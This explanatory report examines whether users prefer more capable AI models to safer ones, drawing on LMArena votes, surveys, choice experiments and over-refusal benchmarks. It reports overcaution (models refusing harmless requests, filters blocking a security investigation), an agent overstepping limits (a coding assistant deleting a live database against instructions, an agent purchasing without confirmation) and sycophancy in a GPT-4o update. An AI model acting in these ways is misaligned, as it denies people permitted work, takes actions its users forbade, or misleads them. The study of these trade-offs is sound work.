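# Users' preference for a better AI model over a safer one, and how consumer demand shapes the pace of deployment

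## What the claim says, and how user choice reaches a release decision

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models, the programs behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before releasing a new model, staff test what it can do and what damage it might cause. Managers then decide whether to launch it, give it to a few customers first, or hold it back. More testing usually means a later launch. A common explanation for short testing periods is that users go to whichever model is most capable, so a company that waits will lose them. Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* quotes a person who was testing OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and told the Financial Times that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster."

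That explanation contains three claims. The preference claim is that users, given the choice, take the more capable model over the safer one. The timing claim is that this preference affects when companies release models. The normative claim is that it should affect release timing, because what users want is the right guide to how fast companies deploy AI.

The three claims need different evidence. Choice experiments and subscription figures bear on the preference claim. Testing the timing claim requires knowing what happened inside a company before a launch, from memos, test schedules and changes to planned dates. Even perfect data on both would not settle the normative claim, which depends on who suffers when a release goes wrong and whether they had any say in it. One claim can also be true without another. Users might care mostly about capability while launch dates depend on the supply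 of chips, or managers might rush because they fear losing users who would have stayed.

### What "capable" and "safer" mean

Capability is how hard a task a model can do at its best. A capable chatbot can, on a good attempt, work out the tax its user owes on a flat they rent out abroad. Reliability is how often a model does what its user asked correctly and reports truthfully on what it did. A reliable chatbot adds up a month of receipts correctly every time and flags the ones it could not read.

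Capability and reliability can diverge quite far. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. For one of their measures, they ran each task many times and computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. A model that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. A model that fails every time also scores 1, since its user knows what to expect, so this measure captures consistency and has to be used alongside others.

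User-borne risk is the risk that a model harms the person or firm using it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Operator, an OpenAI agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering), bought something without the user's confirmation. They also cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

External harm falls on people who did not choose to use the model. For example, a fraudster has a chatbot write a convincing email from a bank and is satisfied with the result, but a stranger loses her savings. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic listed this kind of phishing as a misuse in its 2026 share prospectus, alongside malware and attacks on infrastructure.

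Some failures harm both the user and other people. In another of the Princeton group's examples, a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. An owner who follows such advice risks a penalty, and if the law protects employees, they are harmed too.

When a company calls its new model "safer", it may mean several things. The model may make fewer errors, which nearly every user wants. It may refuse more requests, which makes it worse for users whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. It may be more secure against outsiders who, for example, hide instructions in a web page to make the model leak a user's files. Users would probably pay for that protection if they knew about the threat. Or the model may be less useful to someone planning an attack on strangers, which an ordinary user has no way of noticing. Specialists also disagree about what the word means. Rabanser and colleagues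 use "safety" narrowly, for how bad the damage is when a model fails at a legitimate task, and leave out deliberate attacks. A finding that users "do not care about safety" means very little unless we know which kind of safety they were offered.

### From a thumbs-up to a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how users' preferences reach the company's launch decisions. OpenAI published it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

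Ratings are the simplest signal. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, and OpenAI adds up the clicks when it compares versions of a model. It has also used the clicks in training as one of the reward signals, which are scores that push a model towards answers like the highly rated ones.

Side-by-side tests take a little more effort from users, who see two answers to the same question and pick one. Companies run these tests inside their own products. LMArena, a public site, uses them to compare large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) from different companies. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that LMArena had recorded more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025. Caoui adds that companies often cite their LMArena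 rank when they announce a model, which suggests that they watch it.

Retention is the share of users who come back the next day or the next week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track usage in early 2023, despite some internal grumbling, and that by April 2025 return rates had become an important measure for judging updates. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

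User choice also affects developers through revenue, but consumers have less influence this way because few of them pay. Only around 5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription in 2025, according to a Financial Times figure that Caoui cites, so most people who dislike a model can put pressure on its maker only by using another one. Where customers do pay, switching affects revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. He wrote that people disliked several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. This is one observer's interpretation, and he also mentions data-retention issues with another Anthropic model and a possible seasonal dip.

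All of these signals feed the launch decision. According to OpenAI's account from spring 2025, a candidate model went through automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on sessions with expert staff, and safety evaluations. A small A/B test followed, in which some users got the new version while others kept the old one. Before deciding, the company looked at these users' ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI tracked hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception mainly to follow its overall progress, and did not directly stop launches over them. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised that reliability problems could block a launch too.

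An A/B test helps a company choose which version to ship, but not whether to ship it in May or August. Users affect the date less directly, through what managers expect them to do if a rival releases first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The o3 tester's complaint fits this concern. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that some o3 testers had less than a week, whereas GPT-4 testers reportedly had six months. However, testers who know the schedule don't necessarily know the reasons for it.

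In December 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" memo. He said that a new reasoning model would follow within a week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, Fortune (2025) reported. He also asked for better speed, reliability and personalization in ChatGPT and put off other products, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by AP. Pressure from users can bring one release forward and delay another, and some of that pressure is for reliability.

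A developer's safety policies and legal duties also affect the decision. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they must test for and reduce before release. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of Meta's framework, for example, the company does not release a model it rates "high" risk. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it acknowledges a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

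Harm to outsiders can also reduce sales by damaging a company's reputation, though restricting how a model is used can hurt reputation and sales too. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay or forgo buying, Nolan reported. The dispute began when the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

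### What choices reveal

Stated preference is what people say they want, while revealed preference is what their choices, usage and spending suggest they want. The two seem to differ for AI. Rabanser and colleagues note that unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's survey of more than 80,000 people around the world. But Caoui concludes from LMArena votes that model intelligence is the main driver of demand.

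Economists tend to trust people's choices more than their survey answers, since anyone can tell a pollster they care about safety without giving anything up. Votes on LMArena are also limited as evidence. The voters are disproportionately researchers, engineers and early adopters, who use the models for free and lose nothing by switching. Their conversations average 1.31 turns, which is too short to find out that an agent will someday make an unapproved purchase.

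People's choices reveal how much they value a feature only if they can see it. Safety is hard to see before use, and developers keep private much of what they know about failures in training and internal tests. Published benchmarks may not help. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions.

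Using a model does not always reveal whether it is safe. Someone who follows bad medical advice may never trace the result back to the chatbot. Rare failures are even harder to notice. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 sessions, a person who opens it three times a day would wait about nine years, on average, to see it happen. When someone uses a model to write a phishing email, the victim is somebody else, so the model's ordinary users learn of it from the news, if at all. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, and car repair is the usual example.

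### An invented example

The effect on market share can be large. In an example with invented numbers, model A leads model B by one unit of capability, and B leads A by one unit of safety. Users give a unit of capability a weight of 1.0 and a unit of safety a weight of 0.8, so they value safety nearly as much as capability.

A logit model turns such weights into market shares. Each user gives each product a score, or utility, equal to the sum of its weighted features plus a random term for personal taste, and picks the product with the higher score. Under the standard assumption about the random term, A's share is 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)), where U_A and U_B are the weighted sums for products A and B. Caoui's model of the LMArena votes is of the same type, with weights that vary between people and questions.

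| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users see the whole safety difference | 1.0 | 0.8 | 55% | 45% |
| Users notice a quarter of it | 1.0 | 0.2 | 69% | 31% |

Users' preferences are the same in both rows. Yet an analyst who saw only the 69%, and assumed that users knew what they were choosing, would infer a safety weight of 0.2, a quarter of the true figure. With full information, B's maker could match A by raising its safety lead to 1.25 units. When users notice only a quarter of that lead, it needs a lead of 5 units, and its managers may reasonably decide to spend the money on capability instead.

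The same 69% would also appear if users saw everything and put a weight of only 0.2 on safety, so market share alone cannot distinguish the two cases. One way to distinguish them is to show people the missing information and see whether they choose differently. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *When Life Gives You AI*, drawing on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones. Over ten rounds, participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could hand each decision to an AI system from a pool that included poor ones.

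With no information about quality, participants learned only a little from round to round. When the researchers displayed each system's accuracy, one of two components of its quality, participants avoided the poor systems at high rates. They delegated better, though not more often, and the gain was enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. The gain shrank when poor systems made up most of the pool. Erlei and colleagues argue that sellers cannot be relied on to supply such information unprompted, because they gain by publishing flattering facts and withholding the rest.

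Excess caution can also distort choices. Participants who saw both components had full information, but they still delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

The hidden quality in this experiment was accuracy, which users want for their own sake, so the result supports the second row of the table for reliability and risks that users bear themselves. Harm to other people is a harder case, because even a buyer who fully understood a label reading "less useful to fraudsters" would have little personal stake. This is the usual economic reason for using rules to address such harm.

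## What people choose between chatbots: surveys, choice experiments and switching

People show what they want from a chatbot when they vote for an answer, choose a subscription or switch companies. Researchers have studied all three, mostly to learn how people weigh intelligence, style, price and privacy.

### What wins a blind vote

Caoui analysed 241,768 LMArena votes cast between June and August 2024 and between April and July 2025. A chatbot can win a vote because it is more intelligent or because its answer is nicer to read, so Caoui had to separate the two effects.

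The first step was to measure the style of every answer: its length, its lists, tables and bold text, how hard it was to read, and whether it sounded cheerful or hesitant. A statistical model then estimated how much each of these features affected votes, and gave every chatbot a score for the appeal that style did not explain. Finally, Caoui compared those scores with the chatbots' results on benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding. In simplified form, the utility of an answer from model m is

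U = b × (style of the answer) + δ_m + random taste,

where δ_m = c × (benchmark results of m) + other quality.

Ten more points on a 100-point intelligence index add 0.34 to a model's utility. Under the logit formula from the earlier example, that would win the model 58% of votes against an otherwise identical rival, if we ignore ties and differences between voters. A hesitant tone subtracts 0.22, which would reduce a model's share from 50% to 45%. An answer one standard deviation longer (about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words) would win about two votes in three, though voters differ widely in how much length they like.

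Caoui also estimated how much of users' gain over a year came from better intelligence. The average user's benefit rose from 4.60 on the study's scale with the models available in July 2024 to 6.35 with those of July 2025. If the newer models had still written in the average style of 2024, the figure would have been 5.66. Intelligence thus accounts for 1.06 of the 1.75 points gained, or about 61%, and style for the rest. Intelligence's share was 71% for coding and 56% for practical guidance. These shares assume that people use the best model for each question. If they use only one company's models, the overall share is 58%.

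Caoui counts an answer's length as style, but a longer answer may also be more complete, in which case 61% is too low.

The other 39% of the gain came from tone, readability and formatting. So users do reward capability, but the votes don't show that they prefer it to safety, because Caoui's model contains no measure of safety.

Blind votes would also be a poor way to detect a preference for reliability. Suppose model A makes up a source in one answer out of 20, and model B in one out of 100. In 94% of pairs, neither answer contains a made-up source, so voters must choose on other grounds. In the other 6%, the voter has to check the source to notice. The penalty for hesitant answers may also work against reliability, since Caoui's category includes answers that say "I don't know", which is sometimes the most truthful answer. The average penalty combines those cases with needless hedging.

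Since the models are unnamed, voters also can't take into account a company's reputation, its prices or what it does with their data.

### Accuracy

The most common worry in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* was accuracy. The company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries, and Claude also sorted their answers into categories. Of those interviewed, 26.7% mentioned problems such as false statements, fake citations or the time they lose checking answers, 22.3% mentioned jobs and the economy, and 21.9% mentioned the loss of human autonomy.

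Nearly three quarters of the interviewees did not mention the most common concern, even though each person could raise several. The interviewees already used Claude and were willing to talk to it at some length, so people who had given up on chatbots because of their mistakes are probably missing. Some worries also have little to do with choosing a product, since a person who fears for her job can't protect it by switching from Claude to Gemini.

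Choice experiments resemble a purchase more closely, because they make people give up one feature to get another. *Choosing the Future of Learning* asked 1,705 people to make 12 choices between educational chatbots that differed in nine features, including cost, speed, accuracy and depth of explanation. The two most influential features were accuracy and the "subjective norm", roughly whether people who matter to the user think he or she should use the tool. In *Which features of AI-based tools are important for students?*, von Garrel and Mayer ran an experiment with more than 6,300 participants from German universities and found that students attached particular importance to scientific rigour.

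In both cases, the researchers described the tool's quality to participants, so the results show that people want accuracy when they are told about it. The results also come from education, where mistakes can lower students' marks. Someone using a chatbot to plan a birthday party may care less about accuracy.

### Picking, combining and leaving assistants

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people why they chose the assistants they use. Their survey drew 388 responses in late 2025, and most of the figures come from a second wave of 237. They recruited through Reddit and professional networks, so the sample includes many developers and students, and about 80% used AI chat daily.

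On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated nine possible reasons for choosing their chatbot. ChatGPT's users rated its interface highest (4.06) and the quality of its answers at 3.55. Claude's users rated its suitability for their work highest (3.84), then answer quality (3.80). For DeepSeek's users, the main reason was a recommendation (4.02). If ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, attracts people more through its interface than its answers, then saying that users go to the most capable model oversimplifies even how they treat capability.

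Neither privacy nor safety was among the nine reasons. The closest was agreement with a chatbot's content policy, which ranked first among users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Awan and colleagues interpret these users' answers as a preference for fewer restrictions, but only 26 people rated Grok.

Of 170 answers to the survey's open question about frustrations, 22% were about hallucination and 15% about censorship, mainly refusals and blocked creative work. Just 3% were about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. That figure is weak evidence of how common flattery is, since people may enjoy it or fail to notice it.

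Most respondents did not have to choose a single assistant. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months, and the average was 2.8. Switching also seems easy. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, one in five said they would switch to a competitor and 43% said they would keep their plan.

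The survey also found signs of habit. People whose first AI chatbot was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for those who had started with another chatbot. Awan and colleagues suggest that the first product sets people's expectations. The gap could also exist because people who liked ChatGPT from the start had less reason to try others, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

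Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, found similar results in a larger and more representative survey. Zou, who works at the AI-marketing company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and weighted their answers to match the AI-using public. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% used different main assistants for different tasks.

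Claude's share depended heavily on the task. It was the main assistant for 33% of coding users, close to ChatGPT's 39%. In Awan and colleagues' survey, Claude also got the highest rating of any chatbot for technical work. It makes sense that people choose by capability for this kind of work, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works, whereas someone who asks for a summary of a long report usually can't check it without reading the report.

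Trust had a weaker connection with market share. Among 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher, although ChatGPT had eight times as many main users. Among Claude's users, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Zou acknowledges that the survey can't show whether using Claude made people trust it or people who already trusted it were more likely to try it.

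### Worrying about privacy and paying for it

More than 80% of the people in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, also reports a "stark disconnect" between concern and behaviour among 300 American ChatGPT users.

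Economists call this pattern the privacy paradox. Zou's experiment suggests that people do care about privacy, at least in hypothetical choices, which counts against one reading of the paradox, that they don't mean what they say. Each participant made six choices between two invented subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

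The analysis again uses a logit model to estimate how much each feature and each extra dollar lowers a plan's appeal, then divides the feature's effect by the dollar's. With invented weights, if human review lowers utility by 0.56 and each dollar lowers it by 0.05, avoiding review is worth 0.56 / 0.05 = $11.20 a month, which is the figure Zou found.

| What users would pay per month for | All tasks | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
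|---|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The amounts rise with the sensitivity of the task, as we would expect if participants took the question seriously. But participants did not spend any money, and Zou treats the figures as relative values, not market prices. Zou also left out the choices in which people rejected both plans, so the results describe people who would take some plan. Price was the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

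The share who have paid, 18%, may also understate how much people value privacy. Users can often protect themselves for free, for example by deleting their history or using a chatbot without signing in, and they can buy a privacy guarantee only if a company sells one.

Zou argues that the gap between users' concern and their behavior comes from a lack of information. About 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trains on their conversations. Those who did know had adopted 0.34 more protective measures, out of five, than similar users who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures.

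This comparison makes concern look weaker than it is. Someone at the top of the concern scale would take about 0.67 more protective measures than someone at the bottom, twice the difference for knowledge. Concern explains little of the variation in protective measures because nearly everyone is concerned. Knowledge may also partly result from caring, since people who want to protect their data have a reason to look up the policy. This survey does not prove that telling users about training would change their behaviour, though it might.

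How much privacy matters probably depends on what people use a chatbot for. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) ran an experiment with 1,989 Americans covering five uses: administrative help, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. Purpose had the largest effect on demand, which was highest for practical uses and lowest for romance. Making the product free raised interest sharply, though less so for friendship and romance. Privacy and personalization also affected demand, but the way people interacted with the chatbot did not.

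None of this shows how much accuracy people would give up for privacy, but Benedetti and Blasco (2026) designed an experiment to measure it in *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?* They planned to recruit 2,310 students aged 18 to 25 in six European countries and have each make eight choices between subscription plans that differ in price, accuracy, privacy, usage limits, the tasks they cover and how many images they can generate. From these choices, the researchers could calculate how many euros, or how much accuracy, a student would trade for better privacy. Half of the students would also read that basic AI skills raise the chance of a job interview by about 20%, to test whether this makes them value chatbots more. The registry entry lists no results. Another registered experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, varies price, performance and access, and tests whether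 people choose differently when a public-sector provider is available.

### Safety to other people

The plans in Zou's experiment and in Benedetti and Blasco's did not differ in how much harm they could cause to people other than the user, and none of the nine features in *Choosing the Future of Learning* covered such harm. Participants therefore never had to decide whether to pay more for a chatbot that gives less help to fraudsters.

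*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to measuring how users weigh safety against other qualities. It uses a public dataset called PRISM, whose 1,396 participants were surveyed in late 2023. They rated how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked to several models and rated the answers. Being "safe" and not risking harm scored 80.5, fourth behind helpfulness (89.6), factual accuracy (88.7) and good writing (86.8).

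Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with the participants' ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same question, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Phrases that urged caution made almost no difference (0.05 points), and refusals or disclaimers lowered the score by 2.1 points.

Counting cautious phrases was a poor way to measure safety. The count had almost no relationship with how safe participants thought an answer was, so it is weak evidence that people say they want safety and then ignore it. Chen and colleagues got a different result when they measured each quality by what other participants thought of a model. On average across the seven qualities, people who gave a quality higher priority gave better ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The gap between what people say they want and what they choose therefore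 depends partly on how researchers measure the choices.

Participants also rated their chosen answers 85 out of 100 for safety, higher than for any other quality. If most answers already seem safe, safety will rarely decide which one people prefer, however much they value it. The survey question didn't distinguish between users' own safety and other people's, so the 80.5 combines concern for both. The study also used models from 2023, which mostly answered questions and could do little on a user's behalf.

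Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons was a natural experiment, an event that changes something for consumers without a researcher arranging it. The dispute changed what people knew about Anthropic and OpenAI, and some users moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026.

Measuring the movement would require figures from before, during and after the dispute. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) put ChatGPT at more than 390 million daily users in December 2025, with about 78.5% of the mobile market. Six months later, 58% of the users in Zou's American survey called it their main assistant. The lower percentage doesn't show that ChatGPT lost users, because the first figure is a share of mobile use and the second is a share of survey respondents. Claude's share of users was 25% in Awan and colleagues' survey and 34% in Zou's. ChatGPT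 and Gemini also had higher figures in Zou's, so the two surveys probably differ in whom they reached and how they counted.

These snapshots do not measure how many people switched or how long they stayed, but they do put an upper limit on the lasting effect. Allowing for sampling error, at most about 8% of American AI users had Claude as their main assistant in June 2026, including those who had chosen it before the dispute.

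A jump in downloads of Claude would not show that ChatGPT had lost users either, because people can install Claude and keep ChatGPT. Most of Awan and colleagues' respondents kept more than one assistant. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* examined app-store data for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It found that major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that the leading models took users from each other. These findings give some reason to doubt that a company loses many existing users whenever a rival launches first, although new users may still go to the rival.

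The motive is even harder to establish. Some people may have switched because they objected to autonomous weapons. Others may have disliked OpenAI or the government, or tried Claude because it was in the news. People who oppose domestic surveillance may be protecting themselves as well as strangers. Switching also required little sacrifice. In late 2025, users in Awan and colleagues' survey were about equally satisfied with Claude (3.80) and ChatGPT (3.78). So even if everyone who switched did so out of concern for others, we would not know whether they would have accepted a noticeably worse chatbot for the same reason.

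Of the three qualities, accuracy has the strongest evidence of demand, at least when people can see how accurate a chatbot is. In hypothetical choices, people would pay roughly $3 to $11 a month for privacy, depending on the guarantee, but fewer than one in five users have paid for it. These studies don't estimate what people would pay for safety to others, which doesn't mean they would pay nothing. A researcher could estimate the amount by offering people two equally accurate plans, explaining that one gives less help to fraudsters, and varying the price.

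## Refusals: when safety measures make a model less useful

Users can't see most of the safety work that goes into a chatbot, but they notice when it refuses to help. Some refusals protect other people, for example when a fraudster asks for a fake letter from a bank. Others are over-refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

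Training a model to refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". A programmer might ask this to stop a running program, but it contains the words "how to kill a python". Many companies also run a filter, a separate program that checks conversations and blocks those that look dangerous.

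Safety training and filters both work roughly like estimating how likely a request is to be harmful and refusing it if the estimate is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off stops more harm but also makes the system refuse more harmless requests.

If harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones each day.

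| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,940 blocked requests, 91% are harmless. In general, the harmful share of blocked requests is hs / (hs + (1 − h)f), where h is the share of all requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for half of the blocked requests to be harmful.

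Now suppose the company makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones. It blocks 40 more harmful requests and 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. The change is probably worthwhile if the 40 requests were for help spreading a disease, but not if they were for rude jokes. In both cases, the company will hear from some of the users it blocked, but the people it protected won't know that anything happened.

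### The cautious models of 2023 and early 2024

Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2, both from 2023, became known for excessive caution. The *Claude 3 Model Card* includes an example in which a user asks for help with a science fiction novel. Claude 2.1 refuses on ethical grounds, while its successor, Claude 3 Opus, outlines a plot.

Anthropic used feedback from customers and users to collect harmless questions that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse, then tested the next version on them. On XSTest, a set of about 200 harmless questions that sound risky, wrong refusals fell from 35.1% with Claude 2.1 to 9% with Claude 3 Opus. TechYes described a chart that showed a rate of around 25% for Claude 2.1, so the figure depends on the test. In its March 2024 announcement, carried by AIwire (2024), Anthropic advertised "Fewer Refusals" and better accuracy as improvements.

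TechYes also mentioned rumours that Meta planned something similar for Llama 3. At least one later test found no such change. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared small versions of the models on statements about social groups and found that the share of harmless prompts refused rose from 6.6% with Llama 2 to 8.6% with Llama 3.1. Meta may still have loosened the models on other subjects.

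Anthropic's account shows that complaints reached its developers, but not how common they were. Votes on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, give a better idea of how much users dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these votes, all on single questions. Normal answers won 36% of the time and otherwise lost or tied. Technical refusals, such as a model explaining that it can't look up today's gold price, won 16% of the time. Ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, won 8% of the time, or 4% when the other model answered normally.

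However, ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of all answers. Pasch estimates that such a refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and in answer length. Multiplying the two figures suggests that never refusing on ethical grounds would raise a typical model's overall win rate by only about one percentage point. The gain would be larger for an unusually cautious model or among users who often ask about sensitive subjects.

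### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually give a model harmless questions that sound suspicious and count the refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 214 questions from XSTest and 962 from a similar benchmark, OR-Bench. A second AI model labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of responses with either refusal label. Because the questions are chosen to sound suspicious, a rate of 9% doesn't mean the model refuses 9% of everyday requests.

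A model could score perfectly on such a test by never refusing anything, so Al Hasan and Biswas also measured how often models produced unsafe answers to harmful prompts. They tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are five of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
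| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well it handled harmful ones, so a company can't cite frequent refusals as proof that its model is safe. Qwen did well on both kinds of prompt, and Airavata did badly on both.

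But automated scores have weaknesses. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than human users do, so a developer who relies on AI judges to compare answers may underestimate how much refusals annoy people. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that models moderate content differently on a company's website and through its API, the interface programmers use, so a score from one may not apply to the other.

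Over-refusal was still common in some models in 2026. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept spoken requests and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Changing a model's standing instructions could noticeably change how often it refused such requests. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that, without its separate filters, Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests and handled harmful ones more safely.

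When Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, but its ranking dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, an unsigned Executive Brief article and so a weak source, describes a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling who got the older model at the start of essentially every session, even when he typed only "hello!" Safeguards that affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average can still make the model much less useful to someone whose work triggers them every day.

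### Complaints in 2026, and whether people left

The AI Downside's *'Responsible AI at Work'* (2026) collected complaints from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One user said that Claude refused to draw Sonic the Hedgehog because he is a copyrighted character, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok agreed to. Another said Claude refused to transcribe a punk band's handwritten lyrics. A writer for Android Authority couldn't get Claude to help with a story in which aliens dispute religious history. Some refusals had nothing to do with safety. When Claude blocked a poetry book that was out of copyright, another user suggested an outdated copyright filter was responsible.

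After Anthropic closed Claude to minors in September 2026, several Hacker News users said they would cancel if age checks required them to show identification, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026). One planned to switch to an open model but said they barely used their subscription.

These are anecdotes from a website devoted to AI's faults and from one journalist. They include people saying they intend to leave, but no figures on cancellations. A company could find out whether refusals and identity checks drive users away by comparing users who had met one with similar users who hadn't, and counting how many in each group came back.

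Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, offer the closest evidence on market share. They used LMArena votes to estimate how refusals affect users' choice of model. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but still had larger estimated market shares because their answers were better. The proprietary models' strictness did help weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. However, these shares were estimated from votes, not from subscriptions or usage.

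There is one well-documented case of switching. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the credentials it contained in-house. So capable customers do switch when a refusal blocks urgent work, at least for that job. Hugging Face added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

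### Do capability and safety trade off?

With a given filter, blocking more harmful requests means refusing more harmless ones. A better model can tell them apart more accurately, so a new generation can block more harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones. Claude 3 and Astra seem to have done so.

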